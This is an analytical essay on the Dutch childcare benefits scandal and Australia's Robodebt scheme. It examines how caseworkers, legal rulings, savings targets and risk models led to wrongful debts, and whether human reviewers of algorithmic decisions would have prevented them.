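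Even if officials were right to assume that 80 per cent of the parents were "bad", the results of CAF 11 are hard to explain. About 60 of the 302 parents should have had nothing wrong in their claims, and careful checks should have cleared roughly that many. But Benefits ended the allowance for nearly all 302. Some of the 60 might have failed to respond or lost a document, but this can hardly explain why so few were cleared. Either the officials thought that far more than 80 per cent of these parents were "bad", or their checks could not identify the parents whose claims were correct.

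CAF's weekly reports make the second explanation plausible. The Dutch House of Representatives found that the caseworkers in these reports doubted that parents were acting in good faith or could show that their applications were in order. The reports included the phrase "Licence to disturb". Gerard Blankestijn, the director of Benefits, asked for more attention to the tone, which he later called unprofessional and disrespectful. Veld also received the reports but did nothing about them.

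### The label "malice or gross negligence"

When a parent asked for a personal repayment plan, the tax service decided whether to label the parent's conduct as malice (*opzet*) or gross negligence (*grove schuld*). It only had to find that one or the other was likely, and in many cases no second official checked the refusal of a plan.

The label greatly increased what a parent had to pay. Under a personal plan, the tax service based monthly payments on what the parent could afford. The payments ended after two years, although for three more years the service could deduct the remaining debt from benefits and tax refunds. A parent who owed €8,000 and could afford €50 a month would have paid €1,200 plus any deductions. With the label, the same parent had to pay the whole €8,000 within two years. There was generally no time limit on collecting the debt, and the parent could also be refused debt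 counselling.

Officials gave many parents the label for being late in reporting that their child no longer went to childcare, rather than for serious fraud. According to the Dutch House of Representatives, internal memoranda from 2019 stated that the tax service had refused about two-thirds of requests for a personal plan on grounds of malice or gross negligence. Those affected often had the largest debts and the lowest incomes.

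Between 2012 and 2019 the service applied the label to about 25,000 to 35,000 people. A later check of a random sample found that the label was unjustified in 94 per cent of cases by the standards of 2020. That figure includes cases where officials had not properly recorded their reasons or told the parent what they were, so it does not mean that 94 per cent of these people were innocent. But a label with such serious consequences needed a recorded reason, and in most cases the service could not produce an adequate one.

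Officials may not have judged some parents' cases individually at all. A memo from February 2016 proposed automatically labelling every parent who had to repay more than €3,000 in childcare allowance, without checking their cases, in order to deal quickly with 7,000 requests for repayment plans. Amnesty International treats this as established practice and mentions a second threshold of €10,000 in allowance received in a year. The parliamentary committee received the memo only after its last public hearing and could not say what had become of the proposal. But the 2019 memoranda refer to a financial threshold, so the service probably did use some version of the proposal.

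A €3,000 threshold would have caught almost everyone from whom Benefits reclaimed the full allowance. In CAF 11, allowances totalled about €2.4 million a year and averaged about €10,300 for each of 232 families. Under the all-or-nothing approach, a small unpaid contribution could lead to a debt well above the threshold, and the size of that debt would then have counted as proof of bad intent.

### The finding of institutional bias

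In 2019 the government asked an outside committee, the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen (known as the Donner committee), to examine CAF 11. The committee's interim report of 14 November found that the tax service had acted with institutional bias. Its final advice, *Omzien in verwondering 2*, repeats that the sudden stop to payments harmed parents less than the biased way officials then investigated and judged their claims.

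This is the most direct official support for the view that the checks themselves had gone wrong. If the stop had been the main problem, careful checks afterwards could have corrected it within weeks, and most parents would have suffered only a delay. The committee also concluded that the ordinary legal remedies had given parents little or no protection from this bias. The government accepted its findings. It later emerged that the same bias had affected the other benefits the department administered.

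The word "institutional" suggests that the bias lay in how the organisation worked. An official who told nobody what was missing, sent no reminders and treated every gap as disqualifying would have produced biased results even without any hostility towards parents.

The Dutch House of Representatives' 2024 inquiry covers caseworkers' attitudes in less detail. It concluded that flawed laws and regulations had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes, and that sharing "unsubstantiated risk scores" had worsened the consequences for people. On this account, caseworkers joined an organisation that already classed errors as fraud. That could explain why officials who considered themselves fair might still treat a missing signature as a sign of dishonesty, but the inquiry traces this attitude to the legislature rather than the caseworkers.

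### A skewed sample and strict instructions

In the caseworkers' defense, they arguably had good reason to expect problems, because the model and CAF sent them the cases that looked worst.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 applications contain a serious error and that the model selects 100, of which 60 are wrong. An official who sees only these 100 will find an error in 60 per cent of files, although the rate among all applications is 5 per cent. After a year of this work, the official might well believe that most parents get their applications wrong or cheat, when this is true only of the parents whose files the model selected.

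This makes the suspicion easier to understand, but it does not justify the results. A manual check is meant to find the 40 selected parents who did nothing wrong. If the official refuses all 100, the check adds nothing to the model. The argument is also weaker for CAF 11, where Benefits selected parents because they had used a particular agency, not because of anything in their own applications.

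Caseworkers can more convincingly reply that they followed instructions. In 2013 the Benefits management team decided on intensive checks with "zero tolerance" and no reminders. That June the state secretary, Frans Weekers, visited Benefits and told staff that enough was enough. In February 2014 managers lowered the standard for stopping an allowance from serious doubt to reasonable doubt. Blankestijn testified that staff were then under great pressure to tackle fraud, and that he thought fraud was very widespread. The department also had to recover enough money to pay for its extra fraud checks.

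The caseworkers in CAF 11 did not invent the rule against second chances, and a clerk who thought a couple's papers were in order had no obvious way to act on that. Someone who followed these instructions against their own judgement was deferring to managers rather than to a computer.

Some staff evidently shared the suspicion and expressed it in their own words, so instructions do not explain everything. Nobody appears to have ordered the tone of the weekly reports, since the director of Benefits objected to it. Amnesty International reports that officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". The sources do not show how many staff shared the suspicion, and CAF's investigators may have been more hostile than the caseworkers who assessed parents' documents at Benefits.

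### Deference to a score or suspicion of parents

An official who trusts a computer too much may refuse the same application as one who distrusts parents. If the model had given the application a low risk score, the official who trusts the computer would have approved it, but the one who distrusts parents might still have refused it.

The main events of the scandal suggest that suspicion mattered more than the risk model. CAF 11 began with tips from a health service, and people carried out the visits, decided to stop the payments and judged the documents. Neither inquiry describes a risk score as the reason for any of this. Benefits had already stopped and checked the allowances of whole groups of parents at suspect organisations before it had the model.

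Officials also used computers to follow up their own suspicions. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found an order form from July 2013 for a monthly search of applicants' nationalities, intended to reveal unusual activity by particular groups. In another case, a tip about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led officials to look into all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Amnesty International takes such searches as evidence that the tax service associated fraud with certain nationalities. Officials had chosen the criterion for these searches themselves, so they were not deferring to a model.

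Officials' suspicions could also feed into the selection system. In February 2014 the anti-fraud management team decided to add CAF files to the sources for selecting risky cases. A parent could then be selected because of an investigation into a childcare agency. A caseworker who received the file might have taken the selection as independent evidence against the parent, when it only repeated an earlier suspicion.

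The tax service's register of fraud signals, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), could have had a similar effect if a caseworker looked up a parent and found a colleague's note. But the 2020 inquiry was not allowed to examine blacklists, so it offers no evidence of how caseworkers used the register when assessing childcare allowance.

The difference affects what might have improved the checks. If Benefits had explained the reasons for a score, officials who relied on it because they had no other information could have made better decisions. But officials who already distrusted foreign parents might only have become more distrustful on learning that a parent scored higher for not being Dutch. Benefits' explanation for stopping the CAF 11 payments before asking for documents shows how hard it could be for a parent to overcome such distrust. If officials thought parents would fabricate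 documents when asked for them, even a complete file could not prove a parent's honesty.

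## The view that staff applied the law and the targets they were given

On this fourth view, staff in both countries did what officials are supposed to do by applying rules and pursuing targets that people with more authority had set. Until October 2019, for example, a Dutch Benefits caseworker who reclaimed €8,000 because a parent had left €500 unpaid was following the rulings of the highest court for these disputes, and would have had to make the same decision even if they fully trusted the parent.

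The case for this kind of obedience is stronger than it may seem in hindsight. Voters can remove a government but not a caseworker, so an official who ignores a policy out of personal disagreement takes a decision that belongs to elected politicians. It also makes what parents owe depend on who handles their file. If two parents each leave €500 unpaid, one official might think the all-or-nothing approach is cruel and reclaim €400, while a colleague follows the rule and reclaims €8,000. Officials with more discretion could also use it to be harsher. Some of those who dealt with childcare allowance distrusted parents of foreign origin, and these parents would not obviously have gained if the rules had left more to such officials' judgement.

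Australian officers could add that Cabinet's expenditure committee had approved their scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the committee did so on 25 March 2015, as part of one of 51 proposals for the social services budget.

### A law without a hardship clause

Dutch law gave staff no express way to make an exception for a family. The General Act on Means-Tested Benefits, which parliament passed in 2005, governs how Benefits pays and recovers childcare allowance and three other benefits. After the cabinet rejected the Council of State's advice to include a hardship clause, members of parliament drafted an amendment to add one but never voted on it, according to the Dutch House of Representatives. Politicians were in a hurry because one of the other benefits was tied to a new healthcare system, and they paid little attention to how the law would work in practice.

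Frans Weekers, the former state secretary, and Gerard Blankestijn, the former director of Benefits, told the 2020 inquiry that the law should have included a hardship clause. The clause might have helped less than they suggest. Benefits would have decided which cases were extreme, at a time when its managers saw many of these parents as fraudsters. The Council had also recommended the clause for rare exceptions, whereas the all-or-nothing approach ruined people over ordinary mistakes such as a missing signature. Still, parents could have asked a court whether Benefits had applied the clause reasonably, and the court could not have replied that the law offered no way to reduce a debt.

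### The rulings that Benefits asked for

Benefits initially chose the all-or-nothing approach. In 2009 it asked the State Advocate, the lawyer who advises the Dutch government, whether it could set the allowance at zero for parents who had paid no personal contribution. He advised assessing each case and setting a lower allowance, and thought a proportionate award was possible. He considered the stricter reading arguable, as long as parents could show what childcare had cost them.

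Benefits chose the strict reading and applied it also to parents who had paid part of their contribution. It later extended the approach to administrative errors. It sought to have the courts uphold the choice and did not put it to politicians. The government's later account to parliament does not make clear who decided this.

The Council of State sided with Benefits for years. The inquiry committee asked a law professor, S.E. Zijlstra, to analyse the rulings, and appended Zijlstra's paper to the 2020 report. These are some of the most important cases:

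| Date of ruling | The person's situation | What the Council of State decided |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2011 | The childcare agreement lacked the hourly price, the hours and the duration | There was no valid agreement, so there was no allowance |
| 17 August 2011 | Someone who had to repay housing benefit asked for a reduction | The law contained no power to waive or reduce a repayment |
| 17 July 2013 | A parent paid the contributions for 2008 and 2009 in 2013 | This was too late, and Benefits could set the allowance at zero |
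| 21 August 2013 | A parent pleaded severe financial hardship | Benefits had no power to take this into account |
| 8 June 2016 | A parent could prove that she had paid part of the costs | She had no right to a proportionate part of the allowance |
| 24 April 2019 | A parent had paid all but €115.44 of €11,891 | The difference was too small to justify setting the allowance at zero |
| 23 October 2019 | A parent had paid part of the costs | The law did allow a proportionate award, and Benefits had to weigh the parent's interests |

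Zijlstra divides the all-or-nothing approach into seven elements. Three come directly from the statutes: parents had to prove their costs, Benefits could demand repayment if the proof was incomplete, and parents owed the full amount that Benefits reclaimed. The other four, including the rule that Benefits had no power to reclaim less, depended on how the Council read the law.

Section 26 of the General Act made parents liable for the full amount reclaimed but did not set that amount. In the example of the unpaid €500, if the parent was entitled to €7,600 of the €8,000 already paid, Benefits had €400 to reclaim, and the parent owed all of it. The debt grew to €8,000 only because Benefits first set the entitlement at zero. The Childcare Act did not require that step either, and made the allowance depend on the parents' ability to pay and the costs of childcare.

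So the statutes arguably allowed the practice but did not require it. But once the Council had ruled, Zijlstra thinks, Benefits had almost no legal room to be more lenient. Experts disagree about whether it could have changed course anyway. Professor Marseille, who testified to the inquiry, was convinced that the courts would have accepted a proportionate approach if Benefits had started with one. Zijlstra thinks it conceivable, but not probable, that the Council would have changed its position earlier if Benefits had argued for a milder reading. Michiel Scheltema, a former government commissioner for administrative law, wrote that Benefits should have reconsidered before the courts did, because it was better placed to judge reports of the harm.

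Marseille is persuasive about 2009, when the State Advocate had just described a lawful alternative. By 2016 a change would have been much harder, because the Council had explained in detail why the law ruled out proportionality. But Benefits could hardly say the courts had imposed this ruling on it, because it had argued for that outcome. It told the Council that the law gave it no discretion, and that it did not want a threshold such as 95 per cent of costs in any case, because the figure would be arbitrary and parents might take advantage of it.

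Benefits also found some leeway when it wanted to. It overlooked rounding differences, and it did not hold missing evidence against parents whose documents it had kept for at least three years without acting on them. It described both as matters of evidence rather than proportionality.

The Council reversed its position in 2019 by reinterpreting the same provisions. It cited the many cases it had seen and reports on families' debts, including one family's demand for €34,566. It accepted that the strict rule discouraged parents from overstating their costs, but not that this justified taking away the whole allowance.

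A caseworker could hardly have foreseen the reversal. Zijlstra found no criticism of the rulings in legal publications before 2018, and only two critical authors before the reversal. When so few specialists in administrative law objected in print, it is hard to blame someone with a basic vocational qualification for thinking the law was settled. Weekers testified that even as state secretary he had not felt able to depart from the highest court's interpretation of the law.

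But the rulings cover only part of what the staff did. No court had told Benefits to end parents' allowances before asking them for documents, or to stop sending reminders. The Council found that the way Benefits had stopped the payments in CAF 11 broke the law.

### What Australian staff were told about the law

Robodebt had no comparable court ruling behind it, so DHS staff had to rely on what their department told them. *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024) describes senior leaders promoting a "suspect narrative" that the scheme continued a longstanding lawful practice. This was hard to dispute because it was partly true, as officers had averaged incomes for years as a last resort. Those who remembered doing so had some reason to think the method was legal.

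DSS's legal advice of November 2014 might have corrected this impression, but LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that Holmes found no evidence that DHS received it at the time. A DSS manager did warn some DHS officials in January 2015, but they were developing the scheme, not reviewing debts.

SBS reported that DHS consulted lawyers three times in 2015 without explicitly asking whether averaging was lawful. In Holmes's view, DHS had occasionally asked for advice on data matching and never received an answer, while DSS had advice and did not pass it on. A team leader who assured an officer that the scheme was legal may therefore have sincerely believed it without having seen any advice on the question.

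DSS obtained a second legal advice in 2017, while critics were questioning the scheme. According to Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, this advice described averaging as a last resort, cited no law and contradicted the 2014 advice. The scheme, however, averaged incomes by default. The National Anti-Corruption Commission records that the Royal Commission found the 2017 advice was wrong and had been influenced by pressure on the lawyer who gave it.

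Some DHS lawyers had doubts. Mark Gladman, a former deputy general counsel, testified that he raised concerns in 2017, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). At the hearings, Holmes called departmental advice on averaging "about as lame as you can get".

The most convincing assurance was the April 2017 report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office the departments had misled. The report concluded that the OCI was consistent with the law but, as Neilson points out, did not address whether averaging was lawful. An officer who read only the conclusion would have thought the matter settled.

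The Ombudsman's office raised the legality of averaging again in 2018. In a passage that Self Employed Australia reprints, Holmes wrote that the office was "fobbed off" with the explanation that DHS used the best available evidence and averaged only when people had not supplied information. The government did not change course until the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law.

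An officer was therefore more justified in relying on official assurances after April 2017 than before. The first officers to object, in 2015 and 2016, had only their own department's assurances. The Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on this point concern people far more senior than these officers. It wanted every new budget proposal to state whether it needed a change in the law, and to include any legal advice on that question. Mulgan likewise places major responsibility for the illegality on the heads of the legal divisions and on senior departmental leaders.

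### How savings targets affected casework

The 2015 package was forecast to save A$1.7 billion over five years, or about A$6.5 million a week. Holmes thought the plan to review several past years rested on the assumption that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies must mean a large amount of debt. But a discrepancy did not necessarily mean that someone had been overpaid. Whenever an officer found an innocent explanation, the review ended without a saving and the forecast became harder to meet.

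DHS judged the scheme by completed reviews and savings, and neither figure showed whether the debts were correct. Suppose one officer spends an afternoon obtaining payroll records and finds that one person owes nothing, while a colleague uses income averaging to raise debts against five people. By the department's measures, the second officer has done far better, even if all five debts are wrong.

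Holmes linked the record number of reviews in 2016 to "intense pressure" from senior management. The measures were for the scheme as a whole, so not every officer necessarily had a personal quota. But managers who had to report ever more reviews had little reason to welcome an officer who wanted to spend longer on each one.

Dutch officials explicitly tied checks to money. In 2013 the Ministry of Finance prepared a "business case" that gave Benefits €25 million a year for extra checks, including €16.5 million from Social Affairs' childcare budget. Benefits had to earn the money back every year by reducing the amount it awarded incorrectly. Blankestijn testified that the plan let him take on the equivalent of 100 full-time staff from April 2014. Peter Veld, the director general, said he preferred to pay for additional tasks by bringing in more revenue rather than by dismissing employees.

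The all-or-nothing approach made such a target much easier to reach, which gave Benefits a real incentive to refuse allowances in full. In the invented example from earlier, refusing a family's allowance saved €8,000, while correcting the same mistake proportionately saved €400. At those rates, Benefits would need 3,125 refusals to bring in €25 million, or 62,500 proportionate corrections.

Blankestijn said the proceeds came from ordinary work, such as refusing applicants who did not live in the Netherlands, and many of those refusals were presumably right. But a wrong refusal saved as much money as a right one unless someone overturned it, so Benefits had a financial reason not to look for its own mistakes.

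By the end of 2018 the target was clearly affecting parents who challenged decisions. On her second day as director, Blankestijn's successor, Agaath Cleyndert, had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks. The staff who should have handled them had spent the last months of the year checking claims so that Benefits could complete the business case.

Weekers told the inquiry that he had known about the business case but not how Benefits would meet it. He said that if Benefits had treated it as a target, it was a perverse incentive. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, also said that hard targets were unwise in tackling fraud. Benefits did work to such targets until 2019.

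### Pressure from managers and ministers

In June 2013, shortly after the media had exposed the Bulgarian gang, Weekers visited Benefits and, with Veld and Blankestijn, told the staff to tackle fraud more vigorously. Weekers said that the benefits system only looked socially responsible and that it was painful to see criminals use it. Blankestijn testified that everyone felt something had to be done.

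Weekers was talking about criminals, but other plans blurred the distinction between criminals and parents with a missing timesheet. In early 2014 Lodewijk Asscher, the minister of Social Affairs, received a proposal to force poor-quality childminder agencies out of business. One method was to stop paying the allowance to parents whose records contained errors, whom the proposal called "parents committing fraud". Asscher approved the project, though he later said he had not realised that it would work through demands on parents.

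In late 2013 a committee of ministers softened its language, telling parliament that fraud and unintentional mistakes were different and that the government's response should be proportionate. The change had virtually no influence on Benefits. Rutte, who chaired the committee, conceded to the inquiry that its emphasis on toughness might have made staff feel they could cross boundaries, but said this could never justify what had happened.

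The Australian testimony is more about how managers treated their staff. Witnesses described Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary of DHS, shouting at employees and making personal comments, according to The Mandarin's *Robodebt’s reckoning shows a system capable of countering itself*. Golightly died in late 2021, before the Commission began, and could not reply. SBS reported that investigators for the Australian Public Service Commission later examined the conduct of officials involved in the scheme and found that intimidating senior leaders had discouraged critical discussion and that people often saw criticism as delaying government policy.

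Senior officials also knew that the scheme was not working as planned. Karen Harfield, the DHS general manager for customer compliance, testified that by about September 2016 she had learned that the department was averaging more people's incomes than intended. The OCI went into full operation that month, so a redesign then could have spared most of the people it later harmed. The New Daily's *Top staff 'resistant' to Robodebt overhaul* (2022) reports her evidence and senior staff's reluctance to redesign the scheme. Compliance officers had far less influence than a general manager, and their jobs and promotion depended on the managers who were pressing for more reviews.

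### When following the rule is no longer an excuse

The defence is strongest for a Dutch caseworker who confirmed that a parent had not paid a contribution and then applied the all-or-nothing approach, which the highest court had upheld. The caseworker could still have told a manager that the repayments were ruining people, as some staff did in 2014. But refusing to apply the rule would have meant defying a court on a legal question that few caseworkers were qualified to judge.

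This view fails for an Australian officer who raised a debt that an employer's letter on the file disproved. Cabinet's approval of a program to find overpayments did not authorise officers to ignore proof that there had been none. Equal treatment did not require this either, since DHS could have read everyone's file. The assurances about legality make little difference, because the officer could see without legal advice that the debt was false.

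Such an officer might reply that managers had forbidden staff to use the old evidence. That order reduces the officer's blame, especially for someone on a short-term contract who had never seen a debt properly checked. But the order came from within the department, so an officer who followed it could not claim to be deferring to Parliament or a court. The Social Security Act required DHS to use the person's actual income.

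Many Australian cases were less clear. If someone had not replied and the file contained nothing useful, the officer knew that nobody had shown the averaged debt to be correct, but could not tell whether it was wrong. Before 2015 the officer would have asked the employer for payroll records. Under Robodebt, an officer with doubts could report them but often had no practical way to settle the case.

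The Dutch label of malice or gross negligence is harder to defend than the all-or-nothing approach. The Council's rulings on repayment did not require the label, and it described the parent's conduct, which an official could not establish from the size of a debt. Much like the Australian officer who ignored the employer's letter, an official who applied the label merely because a parent owed more than €3,000 recorded something about a person without good reason to believe it.

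## Would a human reviewer have stopped the wrong decisions?

The four views imply different answers. If Robodebt did its harm because DHS had removed compliance officers, putting them back should have prevented most of the false debts. If officials tend to defer to a system or a superior, or have to apply a bad rule, one more official would have changed little. Robodebt's history allows a rough test, because DHS ran the scheme with officers for about a year before the OCI took over, and DHS brought some of them back in 2017.

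### The 2015 pilot and the manual programme

The pilot ran in May and June 2015, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The first phase covered 1,000 recipients at two sites. Glenn explains that staff at one site averaged a person's earnings before contacting them and could look up the result during the call, while staff at the other did the calculation during the call. In the second phase, with 1,600 recipients, contact-centre staff worked out the debts and passed the harder ones to a specialist team.

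Staff therefore handled every case, but they still decided most of them on the tax data. Only 40 per cent of recipients got in touch after the first letter, and half of those agreed to use the tax office's figures. So at most a fifth of the people in the pilot, about 520, gave staff any other information. Almost 70 per cent of the reviews ended in a debt, and the average debt was A$2,546.

Only 45 people appealed, which was below DHS's normal rate. By the time DHS reported on the pilot, review officers had decided eight of these appeals and changed or set aside the debt in seven. Eight is a tiny sample, and people with good evidence are more likely to appeal. Still, these results suggest that the low number of appeals was poor evidence that the other debts were right.

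Holmes concluded from the response rate that, at full scale, 60 per cent of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were "probably inaccurate", as reprinted by Self Employed Australia. That would be about 520,000 people under the original plan of 866,857 reviews. The figure was an inference about averaging rather than a measured error rate, and some of the people who did not reply would have had steady earnings.

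The budget had assumed that far more people would respond. DHS officials drafted a brief on the pilot for Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary, but in November 2015 the general manager, Mark Withnell, said it would not go to her. Holmes thought either that Campbell had heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing, or that officials were afraid to give her bad news.

DHS had in any case started the manual programme on 1 July 2015, almost two months before the date of the pilot's final report. The programme covered 100,000 files, the next riskiest after the 20,000 or so that officers already reviewed each year. The letters gave the compliance team's telephone number, and everyone who responded spoke to an officer who could listen to an explanation, use judgement and enter the right figures. Glenn thought DHS had failed to see how much this differed from the online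 system it was about to introduce.

But officers no longer asked employers for payroll records. If someone did not reply or replied incompletely, the officer averaged the tax figure by hand. The Attorney-General's Department says DHS's use of averaging increased dramatically under this programme. Colleen Taylor complained about the same programme in early 2016.

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, which covers the taskforce that followed the Royal Commission, counts the manual programme as part of Robodebt. That seems right, because an officer who must average the tax office's figure will produce the same debt as a computer, though more slowly. People who rang an officer may well have fared better than those who later faced the online form. It is hard to say how much better, because DHS launched the OCI without properly evaluating either the pilot or the manual programme,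 according to the overview reprinted by barnoldlaw.

### The manual check of 2017

In early 2017, after weeks of criticism in the press, minister Alan Tudge had DHS add a manual step before it calculated a debt by averaging. Holmes accepted that Tudge partly wanted to improve the system, but found that he also wanted to repair its public image and avoid scrutiny of its fundamental features, which he was not open to changing. DHS renamed the scheme Employment Income Confirmation in February. Until August, it suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review.

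Most of what is known about the check comes from the 2019 implementation report in which a later Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, followed up Glenn's recommendations. Before raising a debt against someone who had not replied, DHS had to confirm that the person had received the letter, and an officer had to try at least twice to phone them. On the call, the officer explained the process and the consequences of doing nothing, encouraged the person to find payslips or bank statements, and described their right to a review.

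Officers could allow more time and replace the tax figure with one from a payslip. They could again ask an employer or bank for records, but this was meant for people who sought help and could not reasonably get the records themselves. If nobody answered the calls, DHS could still raise a debt from the tax data. The check therefore established whether someone knew about the review, but not whether they had earned the money in the fortnights concerned.

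Manthorpe obtained figures from DHS for the periods before and after Glenn's report of April 2017:

| | July 2016 to April 2017 | May 2017 to August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews started | 225,588 | 673,524 |
| Reviews finished without a debt | 38,760 | 79,844 |
| Debts raised | 139,613 | 211,347 |
| Debts later reduced, some to zero | 22,666 | 16,448 |

Reduced debts fell from 16 per cent of debts raised to 8 per cent. Manthorpe attributed the fall to DHS's improvements, but it is weak evidence that the debts had become more accurate. The figure includes only debts that DHS looked at again, usually because the person had supplied new information. Until February 2018, DHS also concentrated on people who had contacted it and set aside those who had not replied, whose debts were the most likely to be based on averaging. DHS scaled up its work on those who had not replied only in May 2018,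 so many of them had little time to get a debt corrected before the count ended in August.

Another comparison is more favourable to the check. Of the reviews that DHS finished, the share that ended without a debt rose from about 22 per cent to 27 per cent. Manthorpe reports a fall from 17 to 12 per cent because he divides by all the reviews DHS started, more than half of which were unfinished in the second period. The rise may also be due more to the order in which DHS took the cases than to anything officers did. DHS had told Glenn that it had never modelled how many debts were too high or too low, so neither comparison has a proper baseline.

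The 10 per cent recovery fee gives a rough idea of how much averaging continued. After the changes, DHS was supposed to charge the fee only to people who had not gone online, telephoned or answered its calls before it raised the debt. Between February 2017 and October 2018, it charged the fee on 92,830 of 253,394 debts, or 37 per cent, compared with 71 per cent before. DHS had only tax data for people who never responded, so probably more than a third of the debts were still based on averaging. The share may have been higher, because other people confirmed a correct annual total and DHS then averaged it.

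Most of the people Robodebt targeted went through this version of the scheme. The Australian Government's 2023 response to the Royal Commission cites 681,292 reviews from early 2017 onwards.

Officers also made mistakes of their own. One man's carer told DHS that the man, whom Manthorpe calls Mr A, had a disability and had never worked. The income belonged to a relative at the same address. A compliance officer replied that Mr A should ask the relative's employer for documents to prove it, and DHS kept sending him reminders. Staff were supposed to refer suspected mix-ups like this one for investigation, which would have stopped the letters. The officer had heard the correct explanation but still left Mr A to prove it.

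Meanwhile, DHS was using a new computer tool to spare many people a review. It had designed the tool to predict which discrepancies would lead to no debt, or to one too small to recover. In a trial with 2,155 cases, the tool correctly identified 93 per cent of those that ended without a debt. Between July and December 2018, DHS used it to close about 67,000 cases without contacting anyone, not far below the 79,844 reviews that had ended without a debt in the 16 months to August. The trial tested the tool only against DHS's own results, which could be wrong. Still, automation could also work in recipients' favour when DHS used it to close weak cases rather than to turn missing information into a debt.

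Averaging alone remained enough for a debt until 19 November 2019. That day DHS told staff in an email, quoted by The New Daily (2019), that it would no longer raise a debt based only on its own averaging. It would look for more evidence even when someone did not respond. Officers had been making calls and checking cases for well over two years by then, but these debts stopped only when DHS changed the evidence it required.

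Trained staff still made errors in processing debts after the scheme ended. The Australian National Audit Office found that staff rated as proficient by Services Australia, the successor to DHS, missed their accuracy targets for new debts in 2021–22.

### Experiments on advice from algorithms

We cannot tell from Robodebt how its officers would have behaved if they had been free to disagree. Researchers have tested this more directly, mostly by giving people advice from a computer and watching whether they follow it. They call relying too much on such advice automation bias, and relying on it too little algorithm aversion.

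Earlier studies reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) suggest that complex tasks and time pressure can increase overreliance on automated tools, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. The paper's own study was of an American child maltreatment hotline, where a computer tool gave staff a risk score for each case. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could compare the score with other information they had about the family.

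The experiments closest to the Dutch scandal are in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022). In three studies in the Netherlands, participants made a personnel decision with the help of a prediction. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Other information in the file gave them reason to doubt the prediction.

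| Study | Participants | Did they follow an algorithm more than a human expert? | Did they follow advice more when it matched a group stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No evidence of this | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No evidence of this | Yes, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No evidence of this | No evidence of this |

None of the studies found automation bias in this sense, but the participants may still have been poor at spotting bad advice. Someone who accepts half of the bad predictions from a computer and half of those from an expert shows no special trust in computers, but still makes many mistakes.

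The result on stereotypes is more relevant to Benefits, where some officials distrusted parents of foreign origin. People in the second study accepted unfavourable advice more readily when it matched a stereotype they might already have held. A caseworker with this tendency would be a poor safeguard against a model that gave parents a higher score for not being Dutch.

The civil servants in the third study did not show the tendency. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal became major news, and they suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no group of civil servants from before the scandal for comparison. Civil servants might already have differed from the other participants, or they might have guessed what the study was about and answered carefully. Benefits caseworkers in 2014 might therefore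 still have shown the tendency.

A larger and more recent study is less encouraging. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025), 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were about as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The participants were not public officials, and their decisions were hypothetical.

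Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) goes further and argues that such oversight often does harm. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require. The policies nevertheless make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems, because an agency can point to the official who is supposed to catch the errors. Green would require agencies to show beforehand that an algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit their justification to public review.

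Robodebt supports only part of this argument. Taylor and other officers could see the errors, so a lack of ability was not the main problem. But the 2017 manual check had much of the effect Green warns about, because it let the government say it had fixed the scheme while still using the method that produced the false debts.

Laboratory studies also leave out the features of the two schemes that probably mattered most. Participants see the evidence that contradicts the advice and can reject the advice without penalty, whereas an Australian officer ordered to disregard an employer's letter did not have that freedom.

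### What a working check would have needed

In one of the OCI cases that Glenn investigated, contact with an official was not enough to correct the debt. Ms D had worked casually for three employers. She had payslips and a diary of her hours but could not work out how to enter her fortnightly earnings online, and DHS claimed she owed A$2,203.24. By DHS's account, a compliance officer contacted her on 31 October 2016 to explain the debt. She asked for a reassessment online on 3 November, and at 2 a.m. the next day DHS told her by text message that it had upheld the decision. On 14 November a specialist recalculated the debt from her payslips and reduced it to A$332.21.

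The specialist had information that the earlier steps had not used, time to work through it and authority to replace the result. The specialist also applied the right legal test by asking what Ms D had earned in each fortnight. Officials must also be able to disagree without expecting trouble, though this condition is easy to miss in a single case. Those who expect trouble will eventually stop disagreeing, as one of the anonymous Centrelink employees described.

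| Condition | Robodebt | Dutch childcare allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Mostly absent: officers stopped asking employers for payroll records, and from 2017 did so only in limited circumstances | Partly present: caseworkers had parents' documents but not the reasons for a risk score |
| Time | Probably absent: managers wanted ever more completed reviews | Probably absent: objections piled up, and Benefits moved staff to work that brought in savings |
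| Authority to overturn | Partly present: officers could correct a debt after a dispute, but some reported orders not to use earlier evidence | Partly present: caseworkers could approve an application, but in CAF 11 parents got no second chance |
| Correct legal standard | Absent: the Social Security Act required actual fortnightly income | Absent until October 2019, though the highest court had approved the standard in use |
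| No penalty for disagreeing | Absent for some staff, by their own accounts | Unclear, because so few caseworkers are known to have objected |

The entries on time are the least certain, since there are no figures for how long officials in either country spent on a case.

The legal standard probably matters most, because it determines what a reviewer looks for. In the invented example of the unpaid €500, a Benefits caseworker in 2016 who had the whole file, enough time and no fear of reprisal would still have reclaimed €8,000. Under the standard that applied after October 2019, a caseworker with much less time would have reclaimed about €400.

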